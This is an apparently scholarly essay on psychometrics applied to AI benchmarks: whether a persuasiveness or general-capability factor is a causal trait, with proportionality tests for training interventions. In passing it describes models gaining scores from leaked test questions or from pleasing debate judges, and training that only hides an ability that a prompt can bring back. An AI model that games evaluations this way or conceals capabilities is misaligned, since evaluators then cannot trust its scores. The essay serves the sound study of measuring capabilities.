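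The same problem affects the developer's three tests, where 51% of the variation in donation test scores is specific to that test. An AI model that is two standard deviations above average at raising money, and average at everything else, gets a factor score of 0.34. That low score is sensible if the tests share a common cause and fundraising talent is separate from it, but if persuasiveness is a composite, the score understates how persuasive the model is.

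No set of weights for a composite is correct, but some are more useful than others. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) makes this point about intelligence tests, where choosing between indices is a practical matter that depends mainly on what each one predicts. A developer worried about fraud could reasonably give the donation test most of the weight.

Calling the factor a composite does not explain why the scores correlate. Thomson's sampling theory, mutualism and process overlap each offer an explanation without assuming a general ability.

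### Many small skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each mental test draws on a large sample of small, independent skills. Tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 skills, all independent and all with a variance of 1, and that every test adds up a random 60 of them. The chance that a given skill is in both of two tests is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so two tests share 36 skills on average. The shared skills give the tests a covariance of 36, and each test has a variance of 60, so the correlation is

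36 / 60 = 0.6

If a large group of AI models takes ten such tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, a single factor with a loading of about 0.77 on each test reproduces the whole correlation table, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. The largest eigenvalue is 6.4 and the other nine are 0.4, so the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor, even though the example contains only 100 unrelated skills and no general ability. The first component accounts for 64% of the variance, close to the 62% in Kearns's table of puzzle scores.

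In practice, most pairs of tests will share between 31 and 41 skills, which gives correlations between about 0.52 and 0.68, so a single factor can't fit perfectly. These differences are hard to see in any one correlation, because with 60 AI models the chance error is about 0.08, twice the typical size of the real differences. A standard fit test does better because it pools all 45 correlations. It would reject the single factor about two times in three with 60 unrelated models, and about nine times in ten with 100. But a rejection would not rule out a general ability, because the fit test would also reject a single factor if the tests had a real common cause and some pairs shared something else as well.

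Training one skill shows more clearly whether the factor is a cause or a summary. If the developer raises one skill by one standard deviation, about six of the ten tests improve by 0.13 standard deviations each, and the other four do not move. The factor score rises by about 0.09. If a real common cause had risen by 0.09, all ten tests would have improved by about 0.07. The factor score alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because it rises by about the same amount in both.

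Thomson's theory never became popular among psychologists. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, summarise three objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests load heavily on the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few skills.
- Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
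- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of widely shared skills should do general harm.

The second objection seems weaker for AI models, because a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to the skills it requires. For example, Maimon and colleagues found that two sets of factual questions fell under different factors. The third objection would be easier to investigate in a neural network than in a brain, since researchers can switch off chosen parts of a network and rerun every test.

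### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, mutualism, which borrows its mathematics from ecology. If biologists surveyed many small lakes and found that those with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plant, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. That factor would arise because plants, fish and water affect one another, so it need not correspond to any substance in the water.

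In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child to learn strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The equation for the growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Without help, growth slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ and then stops. With help, growth stops only when

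xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so that each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus a contribution from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The ceilings on these abilities had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They were drawn independently, so someone with a high ceiling for one ability was no more likely to have a high ceiling for another. When the researchers set every M to zero, the abilities were uncorrelated and there was no factor. When they raised every M to 0.05, a typical ability grew to about 12, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and a single factor fitted well. The results looked almost the same as those of another simulation with correlated ceilings and no mutual help.

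More data would not necessarily separate the two explanations. When all the M values are equal, mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same correlations. Some other arrangements can be told apart. For example, no factor model matches an arrangement in which the abilities help each other in a circle. Mutualism can also produce the layered structures that researchers find in real data. When abilities helped each other strongly within each of four groups (0.08) and weakly between groups (0.02), the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them.

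Under mutualism, two people can have the same general score without having any underlying trait in common. For example, one may have high ceilings for memory and the other for language.

In the 16-ability example, if a developer permanently raises one ability's ceiling by 1, that ability eventually rises by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. Together, the other fifteen gain two and a half times as much as the trained one. However, raising an ability's current level without raising its ceiling has no lasting effect, because the abilities' final levels do not depend on their starting levels.

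It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Learning one ability might well make others easier to learn during pretraining, since a model that can already follow long sentences should learn more from legal texts. But a finished model's weights are fixed, so its abilities stop developing. To test for mutualism, a developer would have to train one ability, resume ordinary training, and check whether the model's lead on other tests grows over a copy that skipped the first step. Under Thomson's theory, the gains on other tests would appear at once.

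### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. In their theory, as in Thomson's, every test draws on several processes. Unlike in Thomson's, some processes, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, are involved in a very wide range of tests, while others are specific to one kind of material. The general processes also act as bottlenecks, so strength in a specific process cannot fully make up for weakness in a general one.

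Suppose an AI model solves a word problem only if it keeps track of the text and gets the algebra right. If the chances of these are 50% and 60%, multiplying them gives a success rate of 30%. Training that raises the chance of correct algebra to 90% raises the success rate to 45%. For a model that keeps track of the text only 10% of the time, the same training raises the success rate from 6% to 9%, which a developer could easily mistake for no effect. Better tracking would improve results on every test that involves a long text.

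GPT-5 seems to have had a bottleneck of this kind on the hidden-token test. Its score became almost perfect once it had a text description of the image, so it could already do most of the planning the test requires, and difficulty reading the image had limited its score.

The general factor in this theory is again an index. *Life Beyond “General Intelligence”* describes IQ as an index of specific cognitive abilities rather than a reflection of an underlying general one. The index can still be useful to a developer, because some of the processes behind it affect many tests, and training one of those processes could look very much like raising general ability.

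### What should happen when a developer trains one skill

The explanations can fit the same table of correlations and still differ about training:

| Explanation | Why the tests correlate | What training one skill should do |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One trait affects every test | Nothing elsewhere, unless the training reaches the trait itself; then all tests move in proportion to their loadings |
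| Sampling | Tests use overlapping sets of small skills | Move the tests that use the skill and leave the others alone |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Move the trained ability first and the others later, if learning continues |
| Process overlap | Tests share general processes that act as bottlenecks | Move many tests if the skill is a general process, and few if it is specific |

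A composite has no row because it makes no prediction about other tests. If one score goes up, the composite goes up in proportion to that score's weight, but whether the other scores change depends on what connects them.

Van Bork and colleagues recommend intervening on single indicators to tell whether indicators share a common cause or directly affect one another. Changing one indicator should change the others if they affect one another, but not if they only share a cause. This works well when the intervention directly changes just one indicator, which is difficult to arrange in a language model. If the developer fine-tunes on debates and the donation score rises too, the rise shows only that the effect was not specific to debates. The training may have changed a common trait, improved a small skill that both tests use, or removed a bottleneck.

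The pattern across many tests is more informative than one case of spillover. If several different kinds of training each raised scores in proportion to the tests' loadings, that would be good evidence for a common cause. If the gains were uneven and depended on which skill the developer trained, that would favour sampling. A developer would need a large battery of tests to see either pattern, and the battery should include tests that the training is not expected to affect.

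### Causes that are not abilities

AI models' scores can also have common causes that psychologists would not call abilities, and Krakauer lists several. Developers design each new model to improve on earlier ones, so later models tend to be better at everything. The models train on overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on them.

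Krakauer estimates the effect of release date by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only what is left. In a sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. Removing its effect lowers the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Unrelated scores in a table of this size would rarely give a first component above about 41%, so the general factor doesn't just reflect newer models being better. However, models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and those differences may explain some of the remaining 77%.

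Release date is a proxy for the computing power, data and better methods that improve models, and is not itself a cause.

Shared training data can produce a factor only if models differ in how much of it they saw or in its quality, because identical training text could not explain why some models score higher than others. For example, if some developers' data included the questions from ten popular benchmarks, their models would do better on all ten, and a factor analysis would find a factor that measures exposure to those questions. A developer could lower a model's score on that factor by removing the questions from its training data, and users would notice no difference in ability.

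Krakauer also looks for signs of a mechanism by removing the first component and examining the correlations that remain. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24 across the five benchmarks. Krakauer concludes that gains in one area come at the expense of another, but the arithmetic of removing the component is a simpler explanation. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero. Five variables with that property and similar variances have an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), may be more informative.

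Of all these causes, computing power matters most to the developer because the developer controls it. If more computation improves eight separate skills, and no general ability connects them, a developer who trains a new model with ten times the computation will still reliably raise its factor score, as Ruan and colleagues' straight lines suggest. The factor changes because its causes changed, without causing anything itself.

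The score would rise in the same way if computation improved one general ability. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to keep computation fixed and look for another action, such as a better training method, that changes all eight scores together. If a general ability exists, at least one such action should exist too. If every action that leaves computation fixed changes the scores separately, there is probably no general ability.

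Whether the factor is a cause or a summary may not matter to a developer who only wants the score to fall. Training a smaller model would lower persuasiveness in either case. It would also worsen performance in mathematics, coding and everything else that depends on computation, so few people would want to use the model.

### Whether a trait needs to be a cause

One response is that benchmark research does not need to identify causes. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that the causal standard associated with Borsboom is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers studying models' internals have found mechanisms for addition and for objects like the Golden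 Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning.

Freiesleben proposes to use a nomological network instead, an idea that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. A nomological network is a set of stated relations between a trait, other traits and observable results, and the trait gets its meaning from its place in the network. For reasoning, the researcher would

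1. list the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and state how reasoning should relate to other abilities;
2. build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task;
3. combine the task scores into a weighted average and check its correlations with other abilities, which in Freiesleben's example should be positive for working memory and close to zero for emotional intelligence;
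4. revise either the benchmarks or the network when the results conflict with it.

This would clearly improve on naming a factor after its top few tests. The developer would have to decide in advance whether persuasiveness includes deception and which tests it should not correlate with.

However, the correlation checks are less demanding for AI models than they look. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. When benchmarks are this correlated, almost any two abilities that improve with scale will pass a check for a positive correlation and fail a check for no correlation. A supposed persuasiveness benchmark that measured only model size would correlate with everything that persuasiveness should correlate with. Comparing models of similar size and age would make the checks harder to pass by accident.

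Freiesleben accepts that agreement with a network does not establish causes. Agreement is only necessary for the network to be right, because causal structures, if they exist, should produce systematic correlations. The proposed reasoning score is itself a composite, a weighted average of task scores. The network could still help with the second premise, since it need not be limited to correlations. Researchers could add the results of interventions, such as a relation for how much training on syllogisms should improve planning.

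Without such results, a factor can still be very useful for prediction. Van Bork and colleagues observe that the general factor of intelligence can predict success at school even if general intelligence does not exist. Likewise, the developer could use the 1.8 to predict how a new model will do on a new sales test, as long as the model resembles those in the table.

The forecast becomes unreliable once someone trains a model on the tests it is based on. Suppose fine-tuning raises only the model's debate score, by two standard deviations. Its factor score rises by about 0.56, and the factor model then predicts a donation score about 0.39 standard deviations higher. But if the fine-tuning taught the model only how to please a debate jury, the model will raise the same amount of money as before.

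## What it means to change a trait

The third premise of the developer's argument is that the factor is a cause within a single model. This premise needs separate evidence, which a table with one entry for each of many models can't directly provide.

### Between models and within one

People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, but each person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Psychologists can detect it by following each typist for several weeks, because a mistake means the same thing within one person as it does across people. In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander argue that factors pose a deeper problem, because factors are themselves defined by differences between people. If an individual changes along different lines from those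 on which people differ, it is unclear what a researcher should look for in that person.

In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that a factor can't cause differences between individuals without also having an effect within at least one of them. His argument uses a theory by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observing a variable from setting it. E(score | factor = 1) is the average score of individuals observed to have a factor value of 1. E(score | do(factor = 1)) is what the average score would be if someone set the factor to 1. If the factor model is right and the factor is a cause, the two are equal. Weinberger reasoned that a variable that makes a difference in a population must make a difference in some part of it, and so to at least one individual. Anyone who claims that general intelligence causes test scores would then have to accept that changing John's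 intelligence would change John's scores.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that there is another way to change John's position. On a factor with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 means only that 84% of the population score lower. If the population's average rises by 1 and its spread stays the same, John's score falls to 0, although nothing about John has changed. His test scores also fall relative to everyone else's. In Borsboom's comparison, Vincenzo Nibali, who won the 2014 Tour de France, could have finished second because he rode more slowly or because someone else rode faster. Whether John smokes, by contrast, does not depend on anyone else.

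The reply shows that a causal factor model does not logically imply anything about changes within an individual, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to change their own AI model rather than its rivals. Borsboom doesn't recommend this reading and concedes that it can't support ordinary research, such as studies of how antidepressants affect depression.

As a precaution, the developer can score every later version of the model using the averages, standard deviations and weights from the original table. A fall from 1.8 to 0.8 could then come only from changes in the model's own test results.

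### Copying the individual

*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) gives the standard definition of a causal effect on one individual as Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the treatment and Y₀ is the outcome without it. Researchers never observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time, so they compare groups. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a base model, fine-tune one copy, leave the other unchanged and give both the same tests. Chance still affects the order of the training examples and the wording of the answers, so training several copies is better than training one.

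Comparing each model with a trained copy of itself can reveal effects that a group comparison hides. Suppose a training method raises persuasion scores by one point in half of 20 base models and lowers them by one point in the other half. A developer who trains ten of the 20 at random and compares them with the other ten will find an average effect near zero. A developer who trains a copy of each model and compares it with the original will see both effects.

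However, *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for*, a paper on long-running psychological studies, points out that data on changes within an individual are neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing causes. Experiments that compare different people can establish average effects, and following one person over time can mislead if something else changes too. Comparing successive releases of a commercial model can mislead in the same way, because the company has often changed the training data, model size and fine-tuning at once.

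A comparison of copies can show that training changed the scores, but not that it did so by changing a trait.

### A surgical change

The most widely used account of what else the developer would have to show comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can affect Y only through X. Put roughly, Woodward requires four things of an action that counts as an intervention on X:

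1. The action changes X.
2. It takes over from whatever normally determines X.
3. It has no effect on Y except through X.
4. It is uncorrelated with other causes of Y that bypass X.

Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. If someone turns the needle by hand at random moments, storms come no more often than usual, so the needle does not cause storms. If they turn it only after noticing that the pressure has dropped, storms will follow, but the action breaks the fourth condition. A drug that works only as a placebo breaks the third, because patients recover due to receiving treatment and the chemical does nothing.

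Fine-tuning can easily break the third condition as well. Suppose debate training makes a model more persuasive but also makes its answers longer, and juries prefer long answers. The model will then win more debates partly because of length. Philosophers call an action that changes several variables at once "fat-handed". The developer can control only for side effects they have thought of. To control for length, they could train another copy to write long answers that don't argue for anything, much as medical researchers give some patients a placebo.

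When X is a hidden trait, the developer also has trouble confirming that X changed. A doctor can check that a patient swallowed the drug without looking at whether the patient recovered, but the developer has no separate way to check persuasiveness, because the evidence for it is the same scores it is supposed to explain. Training on leaked benchmark questions would raise those scores without making the model more persuasive.

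### Two diets

Changing exactly the intended quantity can still have an unclear effect if that quantity is a sum of parts with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example in which researchers believe that total cholesterol causes heart disease, but don't know that there are two kinds. LDL cholesterol causes the disease, while HDL cholesterol prevents it. Each can be low or high, so a medium total can mean high LDL and low HDL, or the reverse.

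Take people who are low in both and put them on one of two diets:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either diet | Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| After the first diet | High | Low | Medium | 80% |
| After the second diet | Low | High | Medium | 10% |

Both diets raise total cholesterol by the same amount, but the first doubles the risk and the second cuts it by three-quarters. The effect of raising total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on the diet used to raise it.

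A randomised trial of one diet would not reveal the problem. Researchers who tested the first diet would conclude that raising total cholesterol is dangerous, and those who tested the second would conclude that it is protective. Neither group could tell from its own trial that the effect depended on the diet. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) reports that real experiments on total cholesterol reached contradictory conclusions. (The protective role of HDL is less certain than the example suggests, since drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart disease.) A developer who trains copies of one model in only one way is in the same position as researchers who test one diet.

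Some sums do work as causes. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that the risk is 10% when the total is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, whichever kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Now anyone who raises the total from low to medium raises the risk by 20 percentage points, whatever the diet. In a simple linear version,

disease = a × LDL + b × HDL + other causes

the total is enough to predict the effect of a diet only if a and b are equal. Temperature is a summary that works. Rubenstein and colleagues note that physicists can reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, because statistical physics explains how the two levels are related.

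Whether a summary works also depends on the outcome. In the changed example, high HDL still raises the chance of another illness, "Disease 1", from 20% to 90%, while LDL doesn't affect it. Total cholesterol therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but not on Disease 1. Similarly, a capability factor could reliably predict how training will affect one benchmark but not another.

### Raising reasoning by one unit

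Suppose a developer plans to raise a model's reasoning score by one unit, and the score is the average of two skills the developer doesn't know about: working through a problem step by step and recalling solutions to similar problems. Three training methods could each do this. One raises step-by-step work by two units, another raises recall by two units, and a third raises both by one.

All three developers could truthfully report that they had raised reasoning by one unit, but their methods would have different effects on the model's score on familiar puzzles in which someone has changed one detail so that the remembered solution is wrong. If that score rises by half a unit for each unit of step-by-step work and falls by half a unit for each unit of recall, the first method raises it by one unit, the second lowers it by one unit and the third leaves it unchanged.

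*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) describes a similar case in the brain. If some neural activity slows a person's movements and other activity makes the person more attentive, it is hard to predict how changing their average will affect reaction time.

If reasoning were instead a common cause of scores on every test, the three methods would affect scores on the altered puzzles in the same way, unless at least one had side effects.

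A post on Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, disputes that the effect is undefined in such cases. It argues that the effects of obesity are well defined even though nobody can change obesity and nothing else. In Pearl's framework, a causal model consists of functions that give the value of an effect for each value of its causes. These functions don't specify how anyone brings a cause about. Someone who cares about the means, *a*, can define a separate operation, Set_a(X = x).

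This is a fair defence of the framework, but it assumes that the right variable is already in the model. In the diet example, the risk of heart disease is not a function of total cholesterol alone. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, because total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause. Pearl's argument would apply to reasoning if reasoning were a suitable cause, but the developer is still trying to find out whether it is.

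### Defining the effect by the action

VanderWeele offers a way to define an effect without first settling what the trait is. The theory of multiple versions of treatment, which VanderWeele helped to develop, treats a vague exposure such as "medium cholesterol" as a label for several precise ones. Leaving out background variables such as age, the effect of having exposure a rather than a* is

Σₖ E[Yₖ] P(k | a) − Σₖ E[Yₖ] P(k | a*)

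Each k is a version precise enough to have a definite average outcome, E[Yₖ]. P(k | a) is the proportion of people with exposure a who have that version. The formula describes an imaginary trial with two groups. Each person in the first group receives a version drawn at random from those that people with exposure a have, and each person in the second receives one drawn at random from those that people with exposure a* have.

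In the diet example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 27% of the people with a medium total therefore have high HDL, and 73% have high LDL. The first sum is 0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 80%, or about 61%. The second is 40%, since there is only one way to have a low total. The effect of having medium rather than low cholesterol is therefore an increase of 21 percentage points. In a population where three-quarters of the medium group had high HDL, the same calculation would give a decrease of 12.5 points.

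So the effect is well defined, but only for a particular mix of versions. For a reasoning factor, the mix is all the ways the models in the table came to differ, and much of it is differences in size. The resulting average is of little use to a developer who plans to use one particular fine-tuning method.

VanderWeele acknowledges that the theory is hard to apply when researchers don't know the versions, because they can't say exactly what the effect means or run the imaginary trial. AI developers are better placed than epidemiologists because they can record the training data, the code and the number of training steps, and run several versions on copies of one model. They can then ask what a specific action does to a specific model, and that question has an answer even if there is no such thing as reasoning.

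Separate results for each part of a composite are also informative, as VanderWeele shows with a study of 76,362 American nurses. An index of social integration added up religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marital status. Nurses in the top quarter had a 21% lower rate of heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. Among the parts, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, and the other three showed no clear association. VanderWeele notes that the pattern may reflect confounding, but it gives no reason to expect that making more friends would prevent heart disease, even though it would raise the index.

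Composite scores are less problematic as outcomes than as causes. VanderWeele considers it reasonable to average several indicators if the people using the average care about each of them equally. A developer who wants a model to shift fewer opinions, win fewer debates and raise less money can average the three scores and try to lower the result, without assuming that persuasiveness causes anything. But the developer needs the third premise to infer from those tests that the model will also be worse at something they didn't measure, such as talking people into a fraudulent investment.

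### Learning, elicitation and willingness

Even after we specify the action, we still don't know what kind of change it produced. Suppose a model wins 20% of its debates before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. It may have acquired a new ability. The training may instead have elicited an ability it already had, for instance by teaching it a format that lets it use what it knows about rhetoric. Or the training may have changed the model's propensity, so that it now argues for one side of a question when it used to give both.

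The developer can separate these by testing the untouched copy and the trained copy in three ways: with the debate topic alone, with a plain request to win, and with the best prompt anyone can find. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| What training changed | Topic alone | Plain request to win | Best prompt found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | 20% → 60% | 20% → 60% | 25% → 65% |
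| Existing ability elicited | 20% → 60% | 20% → 60% | 60% → 62% |
| Propensity | 20% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% |

Training can change a model's propensity to debate well, elicit an ability it already has, or add a new ability. These three changes look identical when the prompt contains only the debate topic. If training changed the propensity, a plain request is enough to make a copy without that training debate as well as the trained model. If training elicited an ability, the copy needs a better prompt, and if training added an ability, no prompt the developer has found is enough.

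A developer who wants to make a model less persuasive can make it less inclined to persuade, hide the ability, or remove it. If the model is only less inclined to persuade, a user can undo the change by simply asking it to. If training only hides the ability, the right prompt can bring it back. Removing the ability would protect against both, but is the hardest change to demonstrate, because failing to find a working prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

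The boundary between learning and elicitation depends partly on how much help the untouched copy gets from its prompt and how many attempts it is allowed. A prompt that contains a complete winning speech elicits only copying. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the rate from 1% to 60% could therefore count as elicitation if the developer allows 100 attempts, but as learning if the developer allows one. The developer should fix the limits on prompts and attempts before comparing the copies.

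### Changing the model or the system around it

Neither a prompt nor a tool, such as a calculator or web search, changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If "the model" means only the weights, neither can change its traits. But users interact with a larger system, which includes the weights, the standing instructions, any tools and memory, and the settings that control how it selects words. A calculator can give this system an ability that the weights lack, and worked examples in a prompt can enable it to do a new task while they remain in the conversation.

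Benchmark scores always come from systems in this sense, because someone has to choose a prompt and settings for the test. The developer's 1.8 is a score for one set of weights under one set of test conditions. If the testers had added an instruction to argue forcefully, the same weights might have scored 2.3. So comparing an old model under one prompt with a new model under another can't show how much of the difference is due to training.

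Whether the developer should try to change the model's weights or only its instructions depends on who controls the rest of the system. If people can use the model only through the developer's own app, a standing instruction not to press users towards a view may be enough, provided users can't easily get the model to ignore it. If customers write their own instructions, or the developer publishes the weights, the instruction offers no protection and the developer has to change the weights. Even then, anyone who downloads published weights can retrain them.

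## How to tell a changed trait from a changed test score

When a developer trains one copy of a model and leaves another alone, some of the trained copy's scores usually change. The developer can't tell from one score whether the trait changed too, but might be able to tell from several, because a change in the trait that affects them all should move each score by a predictable amount.

### The proportionality test

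VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, work out what those amounts are. They call a factor model structural if outside influences reach the indicators only through the factor, and the indicators have no effects of their own on anything later. If training acts on a structural factor, then for any two tests i and j

(change in score i) / λᵢ = (change in score j) / λⱼ

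Each score is xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ. Training that works only through f does not change the average of eᵢ, so the average change in score i is λᵢ times the change in f. Dividing by λᵢ gives the change in f, which must be the same for every test.

Here are two training methods and the three persuasion tests, with gains in standard deviations:

| Test | Loading | Gain, method 1 | Gain ÷ loading | Gain, method 2 | Gain ÷ loading |
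|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions shifted | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debates won | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Donations raised | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

Method 1 passes because all three tests imply that the trait rose by half a standard deviation. Method 2 fails because the donation test implies a rise of one standard deviation and the other two imply none.

The estimated factor score rises by 0.44 after method 1 and by 0.12 after method 2. If method 2 had raised donations by 2.55 standard deviations, it would have matched method 1's factor score with no further gain in shifting opinions or winning debates. The proportionality test works the same way for a developer who wants to lower the scores.

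Measured gains are never exactly proportional to the loadings, so the developer has to allow for chance. A simplified version of the test treats the loadings as known and finds the change in f that best fits the three gains. It then squares the difference between each measured gain and its fitted value, divides by the gain's squared standard error, and adds up the results. If the true gains are proportional, the total will average 2 with three tests. When each gain has a standard error of 0.1, method 2 gives a total of 36.6, and chance would produce a total at least that large about once in 100 million trials. When the standard error is 0.3, the total is only 4.1, which chance would match or exceed about one time in eight, so even a result as lopsided as method 2's can pass when the measurements are noisy.

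### Life satisfaction and mortality

The equality applies to outcomes as well as treatments, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested it on the Satisfaction with Life Scale. People rate the scale's five statements from 1 to 7, and a single factor explains much of the correlation among their answers. Among 12,998 older Americans, the most satisfied third were 26% less likely to die over the next four years than the least satisfied third, after adjustment for health, wealth and personality, among other things.

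Four of the statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", were each associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was associated with only a 2% lower risk, which is indistinguishable from no difference. If one underlying satisfaction explained the link with mortality, the fifth statement should also have been associated with a lower risk, in proportion to its loading on it.

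For each statement, the formal test takes the difference between the earlier answers of people who later died and those of people who survived, and divides it by the statement's loading. With complete records for 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25. It would average about 4 if the differences were proportional to the loadings (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). A sample this large can detect departures too small to matter, but here one of the five statements had almost no association with mortality. The scale may still be a reasonable summary of how people feel about their lives, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't reject it, although no single quantity behind it has uniform effects on mortality.

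This test doesn't require randomising anything or measuring every confounder. If wealth makes people both more satisfied and less likely to die, and affects their answers only through satisfaction, the confounded differences will still be proportional to the loadings. A developer could also run the test on records from released models, for example to see whether all three persuasion scores predict complaints about pushy sales talk. Showing that training caused a change still requires randomisation.

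### Testing without the loadings

The developer's loadings come from a table of different models, while the gains come from copies of one model. As the typing example showed, loadings estimated across different models may not apply to changes within one model. Method 2 might have failed only because the loadings were wrong for this model.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also give a version that needs no loadings, although it needs at least three groups, such as an untouched copy and two trained ones. The change in score i under training method z must then have the form

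change = αᵢ × βz

where αᵢ belongs to the test and βz to the method. Put simply, two methods that act on the same trait must produce the same profile of gains, and may differ only in size. On the life-satisfaction data, with four groups defined by death and earlier exercise, this version also rejected a single structural factor (141.73, against an expected 8).

Suppose one method raises opinions, debates and donations by 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, and another raises them by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. Both results fail the ordinary test because the gains aren't proportional to the loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but they pass this one because they are proportional to each other. Something in the model other than the factor the developer estimated from the table may well be moving all three scores. For someone who has to change a particular model, this could be more useful to know than the original 1.8.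 The two methods must be quite different, though, because two versions of the same fundraising course would produce matching profiles anyway.

### Why a pass is not proof

Thomson's theory provides a case in which the proportionality test gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, every test added up 60 of 100 independent skills, and there was no general ability. If a developer finds a way to raise all 100 skills by 0.1 standard deviations, each test score rises by

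60 × 0.1 / √60 ≈ 0.77

standard deviations. The tests also have equal loadings, so the gains pass perfectly. Spending more computation on training could plausibly have this effect.

Side effects of training can also pass this test. If training makes answers longer, and readers, juries and donors are all impressed by length, all three scores may rise in roughly the right proportions. A pass is more persuasive when very different training methods all achieve it, since each would need side effects that happened to produce those proportions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would likewise count a long run of passes, across many treatments and outcomes, as evidence for a structural factor but not as proof. They don't predict how many psychological scales would pass that many tests. In their view, many of the traits behind the scales, perhaps nearly all, may turn out to have several dimensions, but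 nobody will know until researchers examine the evidence.

A failure isn't conclusive either, because the equation assumes that each score rises in a straight line with the trait, and scores stop rising near 100%. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele simulated six tests that measured one variable equally well, except that three could not register values much below average and three could not register values much above it. With 1,000 simulated people, a statistical test decisively rejected a one-factor model, even though a single factor had produced the data, and a two-factor model fitted well (p = 0.88).

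The same thing can happen when a developer makes an already persuasive model more persuasive. The gain will show on the hard tests but not on those where the model already scored near the maximum. Stretching the scores with an S-curve before the analysis, as Kearns did, helps a little. Choosing tests on which the untouched copy scores in the middle of the range works better.

### When training changes what a test measures

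Psychometricians have a name for what method 2 probably broke. A test has measurement invariance if it relates to its trait in the same way in two groups, or before and after an intervention. Two models with the same amount of the trait should then have the same chance of each score, whatever training they have had. In the factor model this requires one more term:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢf + eᵢ

τᵢ (tau) is the score that a model of average ability gets on test i. Under invariance, τᵢ and λᵢ keep their values after training, and only f changes.

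Leaked questions change τ. A model that has memorised good replies to the donation test's scripted donors will raise more money at the same level of persuasiveness. If the loadings stay put, the change in a score has two parts:

change in score i = λᵢ × (change in f) + (change in τᵢ)

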